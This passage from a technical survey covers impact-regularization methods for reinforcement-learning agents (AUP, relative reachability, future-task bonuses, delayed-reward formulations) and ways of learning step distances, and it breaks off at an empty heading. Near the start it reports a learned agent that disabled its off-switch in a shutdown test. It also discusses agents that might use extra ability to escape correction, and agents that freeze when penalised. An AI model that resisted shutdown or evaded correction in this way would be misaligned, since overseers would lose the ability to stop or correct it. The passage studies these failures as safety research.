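Surprisingly, Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary reward functions in their 2019 study at random, by drawing a number between 0 and 1 for every state. They tested the agent in five small grids, with episodes of at most 20 steps. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it caused a side effect, such as wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a person pacing across the grid.

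An AUP agent that had a perfect model of the grid and planned nine steps ahead passed all five tests. A model-free agent, which learned by trial and error and compared only the next step, passed four and failed the shutdown test by disabling its off-switch. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1.

At that setting, however, the agent never finished a task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can collect no more auxiliary reward. Every Q_i(s,a) is then zero, which makes the penalty equal to the scale and their ratio 1, whatever the auxiliary rewards are. The agent's reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 1. In the crate world, side effects returned when λ was very small. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which is safer than starting low and waiting for damage.

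The agents had 30 auxiliary rewards by default, but five were enough in the crate world. If the abilities to pursue different rewards were unrelated, a builder would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards to find one that happened to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues conclude that these abilities tend to increase or decrease together. For example, a robot that has fallen down the stairs is bad at pursuing almost any reward. Turner told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that when he wrote the paper he had only intuitions like this, and no formal account of why random rewards worked.

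Random rewards over states become less useful as the number of states grows. In the example with ten breakable vases, if we ignore the robot's position and assume that γ is very close to 1, the value of a random reward depends almost entirely on the best state that the robot can still reach and stay in. The largest of N random numbers between 0 and 1 averages N/(N + 1). With all ten vases whole, the robot can reach 1,024 states, and the best of them averages 0.9990. After one breakage it can reach 512, and the best averages 0.9981. Breaking a vase therefore halves the number of reachable states but lowers the attainable reward by only about 0.1 per cent, so at λ = 0.67 the deduction is less than 0.001.

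Breaking the tenth vase, by contrast, reduces two reachable states to one and lowers the average best reward from 0.67 to 0.5, a loss of 25 per cent. Relative reachability had the opposite fault, penalising the first break most and the tenth hardly at all. Raising λ cannot protect the first vase either, because the agent stops finishing its task when λ is above 1.

The builder can avoid the problem by choosing the auxiliary rewards deliberately. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward for each vase, given at every step while that vase is intact. Breaking a vase then eliminates one auxiliary reward entirely. Under the 2019 formula, the scale shrinks as vases break, so with ten vases the loss from the first breakage is a tenth of the scale and the loss from the last is all of it. The 2020 version divides by the number of auxiliary rewards instead of the scale, so the penalty is the same for every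 vase.

Turner and colleagues suggest that the tasks a robot has already learned are a practical source of auxiliary rewards. A robot trained first to handle vases and then to clean would keep both Q-functions and receive a penalty for anything that interfered with either skill. On AXRP, Daniel Filan pointed out that random rewards over the positions of gas molecules in the atmosphere would protect nothing that people recognise. Turner answered that auxiliary rewards should have the same form as the task reward, which would normally refer to objects.

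### The SafeLife experiments

In 2020 Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life. In the original game, each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, and simple patterns can develop chaotically. SafeLife adds an agent that can move, create cells and destroy them. It has billions of states, compared with dozens in the 2019 grids, and its levels are randomly generated.

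The agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The levels also contain fragile green patterns, which don't affect the task reward. The side-effect score measures how much the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode differs from what it would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

A random number for every state was no longer practical, because the agent would have needed far too much experience to learn the Q-values. The researchers used this procedure instead:

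1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. An encoder, a neural network that compresses data, learns to summarise each observation as a single number. This number is the only auxiliary reward.
3. A second network spends a million steps learning the Q-values for that reward, and the researchers then freeze it.
4. The agent trains on the task reward minus the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps, while λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

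Increasing λ during training lets the agent learn the task before side effects incur a large penalty. If the penalty is too large at the start, the agent avoids it by doing nothing. The schedule for λ was slightly different on the two harder building tasks.

The comparison was with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's task reward, relative to PPO |
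|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher after 2.8 million steps |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build, with random sources of yellow cells | 39% | 111% |

Nobody had told the agent that green cells mattered, so a reduction on all four tasks is an achievement. On two of the tasks, the agent also earned more reward than plain PPO. The researchers suspect that the penalty accidentally guided the agent's learning, but they did not establish how.

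A simple penalty on the number of cells that differ from their initial state caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks, though the agent earned less task reward. The penalty had an advantage in levels where little moves by itself, because there it measures almost the same thing as the side-effect score. It failed in levels with random sources of yellow cells, where the agent usually earned no reward.

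The percentages are also rough. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training, usually eight in each set, and the results varied between sets. In separate runs on the first task, AUP with the same default settings caused just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 27.8 per cent in the main experiment. When every episode took place in a new level, AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO at every setting tried. Because the penalty affects only what the agent eventually learns, an AUP agent can still do serious damage during training.

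Raising the final value of λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving.

### Why extra auxiliary rewards made things worse

In the 2019 grids, adding auxiliary rewards reduced side effects without harming task performance, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one. Encoding each observation as 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one also tended to increase side effects.

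Turner and colleagues offer an explanation for the results with the richer encodings, and they have some evidence for it. Their training curves show that the agent had more trouble learning to collect these auxiliary rewards, so its Q-values were probably poor as well. If the Q-values are wrong, the penalty measures something other than a change in ability.

The penalty is sensitive to such errors because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. With the γ of 0.996 used in the 2019 grids and rewards between 0 and 1, a Q-value can reach 250. If the agent can move one step away and one step back, the true values of the two states differ by at most 1. A one per cent error in a Q-value near 250 is about 2.5, which is more than the difference the agent is trying to measure. The errors cancel only if both Q-values are wrong by the same amount. Taking the absolute value makes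 the problem worse, because an error in either direction can make a harmless action appear to change something.

An agent with noisy Q-values therefore receives penalties for harmless moves as well as harmful ones. Raising λ increases both penalties until standing still becomes the best option. This may partly explain why the SafeLife agent froze, although the study did not compare the agent's learned Q-values with true ones. Turner and colleagues proved in 2019 that the learned penalty converges to the correct one in a world small enough to store Q-values in a table, but their proof does not cover neural networks. For later work, they suggest training a network to directly predict the difference in Q-value between acting and doing nothing, which would avoid subtracting one large estimate from another.

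The result for the number of auxiliary rewards is harder to interpret. In every run that varied how many there were, the researchers used an encoding that consisted of a single number. According to their description of the set-up, each auxiliary reward was then that number or a multiple of it. Eight auxiliary rewards would therefore have trained eight networks on essentially the same ability, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of protecting eight different abilities.

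### Work since SafeLife

Some later methods need someone to define the side effects in advance, a requirement AUP was designed to avoid. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), for example, describes a separate safety agent that learns from SafeLife's own side-effect signal and is meant to transfer to other tasks.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that cannot observe the full state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state and compares the expected auxiliary scores before and after an action. One auxiliary score can record whether the off-switch still works. In Nayebi's design, low impact ranks above the task but below deference to humans, access to the off-switch and truthfulness. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability of failure when the agent has learned these scores imperfectly, and concludes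 that the remaining difficulty is gathering data that covers the situations the agent will meet. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiment like SafeLife.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces Q-values with scores from any set of overseers and adjusts λ while the agent is in use. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) treats AUP as a theory for a single agent and proposes protecting a supervisor's ability to intervene in a group of agents. For language-model agents that use software tools, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark that checks separately whether the agent did the task and whether it changed anything without authorisation. That test needs no estimate of reachability, but someone must specify what the agent may change.

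Turner told AXRP that he no longer expected much from AUP as a way to contain very capable agents, partly because competing companies would keep raising the amount of impact they allowed. He separately discussed the more modest aim of stopping a robot from breaking things. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and states that he has no method that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

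### Paying the agent for future tasks

AUP starts from a list of auxiliary rewards and leaves open why anybody should care about them. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the tasks that people may want done later, and give the agent a bonus for being able to do them:

bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ_g F(g) · R(s;g).

Here g is a goal state that a later task might require, F(g) is the probability of that task, and R(s;g) is the reachability of g from the current state s. The factor D is the chance that a new task begins at this step. It equals 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before then.

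If F puts all its weight on the starting state, the formula becomes a bonus for being able to return to it. Krakovna and colleagues instead give every state the same probability. They argue that these simple goals cover many complicated tasks, because a robot that has kept two vases intact can also do a task that needs both.

This bonus by itself would make the robot take the sushi off the belt. To prevent this, the method uses the imaginary reference agent, which has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, up to the present. Both agents then set out for the same goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. If the robot needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the robot's credit for that goal is γ^max(n, n′).

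Suppose the later task is to put flowers in a vase, which would take the robot 20 steps and the reference agent 5. With γ = 0.99, the robot's credit is 0.99^20, or 0.82. If the robot has broken the vase, it never reaches the goal and gets no credit. If the vase would have fallen off a shelf had the robot not intervened, the reference agent never reaches the goal, and the robot gets no credit whatever it does, so it has no reason to interfere.

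The proof for deterministic worlds uses the same formula. Since max(n, n′) is at least n′, the credit is at most γ^n′, which the agent would earn by following the baseline policy. Therefore, without a task reward, no other policy can do better than the baseline.

The experiments used a version with exact reachabilities and a version with learned ones. In the learned version, one small neural network processed the current state, another processed the goal, and the program combined their outputs to estimate reachability. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode, with the baseline policy in use.

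| World | No bonus | Exact reachability | Learned reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (interference) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes, two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes, three coins | 3 | Out of memory | 1.04 |

The last column gives some of the most direct evidence on combining learned reachability with protection against side effects. The learned version removed 88 per cent of the side effects in the Vase world, but only 65 per cent in the largest puzzle. The researchers chose the largest β that left the exact agents with full task reward, but required only 90 per cent from the learned agents. Without the baseline policy, the learned version interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode, so the filter kept most of its value even with imperfect estimates.

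A little algebra shows that the equivalence with relative reachability depends on the baseline. In a deterministic world the credit for a goal is the smaller of two reachabilities, and

min(R(s;g), R(s′;g)) = R(s′;g) − max(R(s′;g) − R(s;g), 0).

If every goal is equally likely, averaging over goals turns the last term into relative reachability. The bonus is then the average reachability from the baseline state, minus the relative reachability penalty. The agent cannot affect that average under the ordinary inaction baseline, but it can under the stepwise baseline, because the baseline state then depends on the agent's earlier actions. It could increase its bonus by taking the sushi off the belt, which keeps more states reachable from later baselines. Combining the future-task bonus with the stepwise baseline therefore brings back the interference that the filter was meant to prevent.

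The two methods also treat time differently. Suppose the task forces the robot to break an egg at the start, which causes a constant deviation d. Relative reachability imposes a penalty of β · d at every step until the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is about 10.5 times β · d if the task takes 10 steps and 19 times β · d if it takes 20. This gives the robot a reason to hurry after an unavoidable side effect, and hurrying may cause more side effects. Under the future-task weighting, the total penalty is β · d however long the task takes, because the steps before the end have a smaller weight that exactly offsets their number.

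If all goals are equally likely, the bonus also has the problem of the tenth vase. Krakovna and colleagues again suggest using human feedback, here to learn F.

### When the designer reveals the true reward later

Both methods assume that the designer's first reward is probably wrong or incomplete. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) uses this idea to define the side effect problem. A human knows the true reward, while the agent knows only how probable each possible reward is. The agent must choose how to act until the human reveals the true reward, which it then pursues perfectly. A side effect is harmful in this game if it leaves the agent less able to do what the human turns out to want, and this harm corresponds to regret over the reward the agent could have earned.

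If there is a fixed probability p that the human reveals the reward at any given step, the best behaviour before that moment is to maximise

R′(s) = (1 − p) · (average reward in s) + p · (average optimal value from s),

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Both averages run over the rewards that the human might have in mind. The first part is the designer's best current guess about the task, and the second is the agent's ability to do well once it knows better. The future-task approach is approximately the case in which every possible reward pays for reaching one particular state.

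The formula penalizes a side effect more when the designer expects to correct the agent sooner. Suppose that a shortcut through a vase gives the robot a one-time reward of 2, and that breaking the vase lowers the average optimal value of the current state and every later one by 20. With γ = 0.99, the total loss is p · 20 / (1 − (1 − p)γ). If the expected wait for a correction is 20 steps, p is 0.05 and the loss is 16.8, far more than the gain of 1.9. If the expected wait is 1,000 steps, the loss is 1.8 and the gain is 2.0, so the robot breaks the vase. A designer who rarely checks on the robot would have to protect the vase in some other way.

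Turner and colleagues used the definition to score AUP agents in the crate world and the world with the pacing person. They revealed the reward after 10 steps, calculated how well the agent could do from there, and compared the result with an ordinary agent's. Over 1,000 random rewards in the crate world, the AUP agent scored higher in 78 per cent of cases, with a median advantage of about 10. In the other world it scored higher in only 49 per cent, with a median difference of almost exactly zero, and the researchers could not explain why. AUP had a large advantage in both worlds when the true reward was the intended one, with a penalty for the side effect. But it was built to pass those tests, so the results on random rewards are more informative.

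The researchers also removed the absolute value from the penalty, so that the agent was penalised for gains in ability and rewarded for losses. This agent behaved exactly like the AUP agent in both worlds, although one would expect it to wedge the crate in the corner more willingly. These tests therefore cannot show that the absolute value was responsible for the good behaviour.

Turner and colleagues do not prove that AUP solves their game, and there is reason to doubt that it could do so exactly. In the game, the agent's actions do not affect when it is corrected, so it cannot avoid correction. Greater ability is therefore always welcome, and R′ rewards it. AUP penalises greater ability because a real agent might use it to escape correction. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and say that choosing the baseline and which changes to count is more of an art than a science.

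### What each method has to estimate

The methods ask for different things from the agent's learning and from the builder's judgement.

| Method | What the agent must estimate | What the builder must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Reachability of every state from the present state and the baseline | Weights on states |
| AUP | Q-values of each auxiliary reward, for the action and for the no-op | Auxiliary rewards |
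| Future tasks | Reachability of sampled goals from the present state and the baseline | Probabilities of later tasks |
| Delayed reward | Average optimal value over all plausible true rewards | Probabilities of true rewards, and time until correction |

With five auxiliary rewards and five possible actions, the living room with ten vases requires about 2.6 million Q-values, compared with some 10 billion entries for relative reachability. However, each new auxiliary reward needs its own training, and anything the builder left out is unprotected. The future-task approach can add a goal without further training because a single network takes the goal as an input, but that network has to produce sensible outputs for goals it may rarely have been trained on.

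AUP and the future-task approach both measure the agent's own abilities and, as *Be Considerate* (2021) points out, assume that the agent would use them optimally. But a learned Q-value reflects only what the agent has learned so far. If a robot has never learned to water a plant, its estimated ability to do so is close to zero, so killing the plant appears harmless.

A learned step distance could serve either method. If each auxiliary reward is 1 for reaching a particular target, its Q-value in a deterministic world is γ^d, where d counts the steps to the target, including the first action. The AUP penalty for that target is the difference between two such terms. With γ = 0.99, an action that leaves an intact vase 120 steps away instead of 20 lowers the Q-value for reaching it from 0.82 to 0.30, a penalty of 0.52 before scaling. One distance function could replace the separate networks for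 each auxiliary reward if the robot can learn distances accurately enough to tell 20 steps from 120.

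## Learning step distances from experience

The robot needs a distance model to distinguish a vase 20 steps away from one 120 steps away. This model is a neural network that takes two states and estimates the number of steps from the first to the second. The builder trains it on trajectories, which are ordered records of the states and actions in earlier runs. Some training methods estimate the behaviour distance, which is the number of steps the recorded agent took, while others estimate the shortest distance, which is the number the best policy would take. An impact penalty needs the shortest distance because reachability assumes the best policy.

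### Regression on elapsed steps

The simplest method is to count. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, take two states s_i and s_j from the same trajectory, with s_j the later one, and train the network to predict the elapsed steps j − i. The loss is the squared error:

½ · E[(d(s_i, s_j) − (j − i))²].

The network learns the average number of steps the recorded policy took between the two states in episodes where it visited both. With the negative of this distance as its reward, a real robot hand learned in eight hours to turn a valve by 180 degrees, using camera images and ten human preference labels. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) still uses a version of this method. Its training pairs come from runs simulated by a learned model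 of the world. The target is the number of elapsed steps divided by the length of the run, so a journey longer than one run has no training target.

Suppose a recorded agent wandered for 40 steps between a kitchen and a living room that are 5 steps apart. Regression on that recording gives a distance of 40. Hartikainen and colleagues avoid this error by alternating between measuring distances and improving the policy, and they prove that under certain assumptions the policy eventually takes the shortest path. Their method requires new recordings from each improved policy, which a builder with a fixed set of recordings can't collect.

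Regression can also make distances too short. If a repair takes 50 steps half the time and 150 steps otherwise, but only 100 steps of the episode remain, the recordings contain only the quick repairs. The model then learns 50 steps when the true average is 100. Hartikainen and colleagues did not find this a major limitation, since the bias is smaller for short distances, but the return distances that matter most to an impact penalty are long. Attempts that never reach the target state also provide no training pairs, so a repair that usually fails can look quick. Their agent partly compensates by minimising the sum of distances along its whole path, which discourages risky moves, but a penalty that uses the distance directly lacks this correction.

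### What a wandering agent does to a penalty

If the model overestimates the number of steps back, the penalty can be too high. With γ = 0.99 and the true distance, walking from the kitchen to the living room lowers the reachability of the kitchen from 1 to 0.95, a loss of 0.05. With the learned distance of 40 steps, the loss is 0.33, almost seven times as large, and the robot may avoid harmless trips.

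The same error can hide damage. Suppose the recorded agent took 40 steps because it always went round through the garden, and the robot now jams the direct door between the rooms. The shortest distance rises from 5 to 40, and reachability falls from 0.95 to 0.67. The model gives 40 steps both before and after, so the penalty is zero. A builder therefore can't treat distances that are too long as a safety margin, because they make the robot more cautious only when they apply to the state after its action, and they lower the penalty for damage when they apply to the baseline.

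### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning builds long distances out of single steps. The training data are recorded transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The builder pairs each transition with a goal g, which can be any recorded state, and trains the network so that

d(s,a,g) = 1 + min over actions a′ of d(s′,a′,g),

with a distance of 0 at the goal. The minimum lets the estimate drop below the number of steps in any one recording. If separate recordings cover each of the five direct steps between the kitchen and the living room, the model can learn a distance of 5 even though every recorded trip took 40.

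*Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) trains such a model with a reward of −1 per step, so a state's value is minus its distance from the goal. An unreachable goal then has a value of minus infinity, which an ordinary network cannot output. The paper replaces the single number with probabilities over a row of bins, one for each number of steps, with the last bin covering every distance of N or more. Each update shifts the predicted probabilities along by one bin. This makes training stable, but with 100 bins, a repair that takes 300 steps and an impossible one both fall into the last bin.

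Each target contains an earlier estimate, so errors can build up over long distances. Eysenbach and colleagues rely only on short predicted distances. They treat recorded states as points on a map, join two points when the predicted distance between them is below a cut-off, and search for the shortest route. Their agent reached goals more than 100 steps away in simple mazes, where the same policy without the search usually failed. The search also follows any false short cut, which they call a "wormhole". Averaging the distances from several separately trained networks, or taking the largest, was crucial on tasks with images. In an impact penalty, a wormhole from a broken vase back to an intact one would reduce the penalty for breaking the vase to almost zero.

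### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains the network to recognise which states follow which. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, pair each recorded state and action with a state K steps later in the same trajectory. K is random and averages about 100 steps when γ = 0.99. In a batch of N such pairs, the network has to match each later state g_i with its own starting point, by minimising the average of

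−log [ e^(−d(s_i,a_i,g_i)) / Σ_j e^(−d(s_j,a_j,g_i)) ].

The loss is small when the true pair is close together and the mismatched pairs are far apart. If the network is built to satisfy the triangle inequality, the loss is lowest when the network outputs the successor distance of the recorded policy. This distance equals −ln of the average of γ^N, where N is now the number of steps the recorded policy takes to arrive.

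This method accounts for failures, which regression ignores. If the recorded agent reaches the living room in 40 steps on half of its attempts and never on the others, the average of γ^N is 0.33, which converts to about 109 steps. Regression still gives 40. The method also estimates long distances directly, so errors do not build up from step to step. However, it measures behaviour distance, so the rooms look far apart if the agent wanders in every recording. Myers and colleagues note that methods of this kind often beat temporal-difference learning in practice, so it remains unclear which of the two errors is worse.

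### Stitching and the triangle inequality

Suppose the recordings show a journey from A to B in 3 steps and another from B to C in 4, but none from A to C. Regression has no target for the missing pair. By the triangle inequality, the distance from A to C is at most 7, though an unrecorded shortcut might make it less. Researchers call combining separate recordings in this way stitching. Temporal-difference learning can stitch by passing estimates back through B one step at a time, while a quasimetric network does it through its structure, which makes its distance estimates always satisfy the triangle inequality.

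*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common designs. The Interval Quasimetric Embedding measures the total length covered by a set of overlapping intervals. The Metric Residual Network adds a symmetric distance to an asymmetric one. An encoder turns each state into a list of numbers, and in its simplest form the asymmetric part is

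d(x,y) = max over m of max(0, x_m − y_m),

where x_m and y_m are the m-th numbers for the two states. If the encoder turns an intact vase into (3, 0) and a broken one into (0, 300), the distance from intact to broken is 3 and the way back is 300.

The triangle inequality follows from one line of algebra. For every m,

x_m − z_m = (x_m − y_m) + (y_m − z_m) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z),

so the largest of these differences obeys the same limit. This is true whatever the encoder does, even before training. Once the network gives 3 for A to B and 4 for B to C, it can't give more than 7 for A to C.

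Elapsed-step regression would conflict with this structure because the five direct steps between the rooms imply a distance of at most 5, while the wandering trajectory gives a target of 40, and no quasimetric can fit both. Wang and colleagues therefore use a different objective in Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning (QRL), which pushes random pairs of states as far apart as possible while keeping the distance across every recorded transition to at most 1. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, which stops when the shortest chain is tight. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the learned distance in a deterministic world is the shortest one. If no chain of recorded transitions joins two states, nothing limits the distance between them, so a journey missing from the data gets a very large distance.

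The table shows the distance each method would give between the two rooms if every recorded trip between them took 40 steps and other recordings covered each step of the direct route separately.

| Method | Training data | What the loss does | Quantity estimated | Distance between the rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Two states from one trajectory | Matches the elapsed steps | Average steps of the recorded policy when it arrives | 40 |
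| Temporal-difference | Single transitions, with any recorded goal | Matches 1 plus the smallest distance from the next state | Shortest distance | 5 |
| Contrastive | True pairs and mismatched pairs | Picks out the true pairs | Discounted distance under the recorded policy | 40 or more |
| QRL | Single transitions and random pairs | Pushes pairs apart, holds transitions to 1 | Shortest distance in a deterministic world | 5 |

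Wang and colleagues also made one of the few comparisons with true distances. In MountainCar, a car must climb a hill, and gravity makes journeys in opposite directions very different. They divided the car's positions and speeds into a grid of 160 by 160 cells to compute the exact distances, and trained each method on recordings of random driving. Only QRL accurately recovered the pattern of distances for both single and multiple goals. The same objective with a symmetric distance failed, and so did contrastive learning, which didn't even estimate the behaviour distance well. This is good evidence for QRL in a small deterministic world with two variables.

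### The OGBench tests

Most recent work uses *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 8 types of environment and 85 datasets. An agent learns from fixed recordings and then has to reach goals that the benchmark specifies. The tasks include mazes, object handling and drawing, and test stitching, long journeys and control under randomness. In the main mazes, the agent is a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid with 21 joint controls. The "navigate" datasets contain journeys to random goals, the "stitch" datasets only short journeys, and the "explore" datasets noisy wandering. Some mazes have teleporters that send the agent to a random exit.

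Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD), which Myers and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with the contrastive behaviour distance and pushes it towards the shortest one. It uses a quasimetric network and two further conditions. The first treats "in state s, about to take action a" as a point of its own, written (s,a), and sets the distance from s to that point to zero, because choosing an action takes no time. The triangle inequality then gives d(s,g) ≤ d((s,a),g) for every action, so the distance from a state can't exceed the distance after its best action. The second condition averages over random outcomes:

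e^(−d((s,a),g)) = γ · E[e^(−d(s′,g))].

Replacing e^(−d) with R turns the two conditions into the one-step recursion for reachability, so TMD estimates the same quantity that relative reachability uses. Suppose glue has a 0.05 probability of mending a vase in one step and otherwise ruins it permanently. The second condition gives a reachability of about 0.05. If the recordings include one successful repair, QRL gives 0.99 because it treats that step as one that always works.

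Myers and colleagues prove that TMD reaches the optimal distance if the recorded policy covers every state and action. The household robot would need recordings in which somebody breaks vases and tries to repair them. In practice, a weight ζ sets how strongly the two conditions pull the learned distance away from recorded behaviour. The researchers choose ζ according to how much stitching and randomness they expect.

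In a teleporter maze with a point agent and stitch data, TMD reached 29 per cent of its goals, compared with 9 per cent for QRL and 4 per cent for contrastive learning. But simple imitation of the recordings scored 32 per cent, and a value-learning method with no quasimetric structure scored 44 per cent. With the ant and explore data, TMD scored 50 per cent, QRL 2 per cent and the same value-learning method 32 per cent. TMD clearly improves on earlier quasimetric methods in random mazes, but a method can do well there without the triangle inequality.

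Multistep quasimetric estimation (MQE), by Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the next state in this condition with a waypoint w, a state k steps later in the same trajectory:

e^(−d((s,a),g)) = E[γ^k · e^(−d(w,g))].

Usually k is random, but with probability 0.2 (0.1 when the agent sees images) the waypoint is the next state. The longer jumps carry information across a large maze quickly. On the hardest humanoid stitching task, an agent trained on this mixture reached 26.5 per cent of the goals, while one trained only on single steps reached none.

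The jumps also bring back some of the behaviour distance. If the waypoint is the living room and the recorded agent wandered for 40 steps to get there, the update uses 40. Zheng and colleagues describe the result as optimal learning "under the bias of behavioral dynamics". They prove that, in a small world with full coverage, the new policy does at least as well as the recorded one, but not that it recovers the shortest distance.

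MQE nevertheless reached 36.3 per cent of its goals over 95 tasks, compared with 13.0 per cent for TMD and 9.8 per cent for QRL. On a real robot arm, after training on recordings of single tasks, it moved two objects in sequence in 10 of 15 trials and four objects in 2 of 15. No other method that Zheng and colleagues tested moved four objects in sequence.

### ReQRL and the shape of possible movement

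QRL limits distances only across recorded transitions, so how distance changes along other movements depends on how the network generalises. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) instead makes the distance change at the same rate everywhere. This assumes that the agent can move equally fast in every direction, but a car has to turn and drive forwards and backwards to end up a metre to its left.

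*Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, October 2026) introduced ReQRL. The method fits a linear model of how actions change the state and runs it forward k steps to find the movements an agent could make in that time. It then trains the network so that the best of these movements reduces the distance to the goal by exactly one unit, which represents k steps. An additional condition discourages the distance from falling as the agent heads into a wall. Otherwise, ReQRL pushes states apart as QRL does. The researchers use k = 1 for the point, 12 for the ant and 48 for the humanoid.

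The table gives percentage success rates in the "giant" mazes. The figures for the first three methods come from Zheng and colleagues, and those in the last column come from Yamada and colleagues.

| Agent and data | QRL | TMD | MQE | ReQRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, navigate | 69 | 40 | 73 | 91 |
| Point, stitch | 50 | 9 | 59 | 81 |
| Ant, stitch | 0.4 | 3 | 35 | 67 |
| Humanoid, navigate | 0.4 | 9 | 47 | 86 |
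| Humanoid, stitch | 0.4 | 6 | 27 | 79 |

Part of ReQRL's lead may come from its two-level policy, which picks a nearby waypoint and then walks to it, whereas MQE uses a single policy. ReQRL still leads Giammarino and Qureshi's method, which also has two levels, by 67 per cent to 41 per cent in the giant ant maze with stitch data. ReQRL agents also touched the walls less. In the medium ant maze with explore data, the ReQRL agent did so on 1 per cent of time steps, compared with 21 per cent for QRL. Wall contact is the closest these experiments come to measuring side effects, though bumping into a wall changes nothing permanently.

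Yamada and colleagues also prove that, if the training conditions hold closely enough, the learned distance differs from the true one by at most η times the true distance, plus an allowance for errors near the goal. With η = 0.1 and no error near the goal, a return distance of 300 steps could be off by up to 30. A penalty needs this kind of guarantee, but the proof applies to deterministic worlds and uses the true set of possible movements, which the working system estimates from data. In the maze experiments, the distance model receives only the agent's position on the floor, so it would give the same distances whether a vase was whole or broken.

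### Success rates and accurate distances

OGBench scores these methods on whether the agent reaches its goals, not on how accurate their distances are. None of the papers on TMD, MQE or ReQRL uses the distances in an impact penalty.

An agent can score well at reaching goals even if its learned distances are badly scaled, because to choose an action it only has to know which option brings it closer to the goal. *Dual Advantage Fields* (Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about learned values. If a model multiplied every distance by ten, the agent would choose the same actions toward its goal, but a penalty based on reachability would change a great deal. Moving an intact vase from 20 to 120 steps away should lower its reachability by 0.52. If the model gives those distances as 200 and 1,200, the drop is only 0.13.

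Zheng and colleagues compare the learned distances of several methods as heat maps of a maze, but they compare only the pattern, because their policy training removes the scale. Bao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *NFTR*, go further and use the triangle inequality to judge waypoints whether or not the distances are accurate. They give less weight to a waypoint the more it lengthens the learned route. This is sensible for navigation, but a builder who wants to set a penalty for breaking a vase needs the actual number of steps.

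Mazes also don't test much of what a penalty has to measure. An ant can usually walk back the way it came, so its success rate hardly tests whether the model can tell when returning takes more steps than going. A builder could test this directly by computing true distances in both directions in a small simulated room and comparing them with the model's, as Wang and colleagues did in MountainCar.

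### From near goals to far ones

Long distances are hard to learn because small relative errors become large in absolute terms. Giammarino and Qureshi analyse a toy agent that moves along a line and has value estimates with random errors proportional to the distance from the goal. With errors of 10 per cent, the estimates for states 99 and 101 steps from the goal are each off by about 10 steps. If the errors are independent, the agent wrongly picks the farther state about 44 per cent of the time.

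In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) ask when an agent that has mastered near goals can also reach far ones. They prove that if a policy follows a quasimetric and is optimal for every pair of states less than some distance c apart, it is optimal for all pairs. A goal nearly 2c away has a waypoint roughly halfway along the shortest route, and both halves are shorter than c. The policy chooses the same action whether it aims at the waypoint or the goal, so it is optimal up to 2c. Repeating the argument extends this to 4c, and so on.

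In practice, the success rate falls with each doubling of the distance. If it falls by a tenth each time, an agent that always reaches goals 5 steps away will reach about 53 per cent of goals 320 steps away. Zheng and colleagues used MQE to train an ant on fragments 4 metres long, then tested it in a maze that can take 4,000 steps to cross. The ant reached 27.6 per cent of its goals, and no other method exceeded 0.5 per cent.

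The theorem requires the agent to have mastered nearby goals everywhere, and *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* excludes states the agent has never seen. For the household robot, restoring a broken vase might mean fetching glue, joining the pieces and putting the vase back on its shelf. If the robot has learned everything except how to join the pieces, it lacks the one step that the return distance depends on.

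### When the quasimetric assumption is wrong

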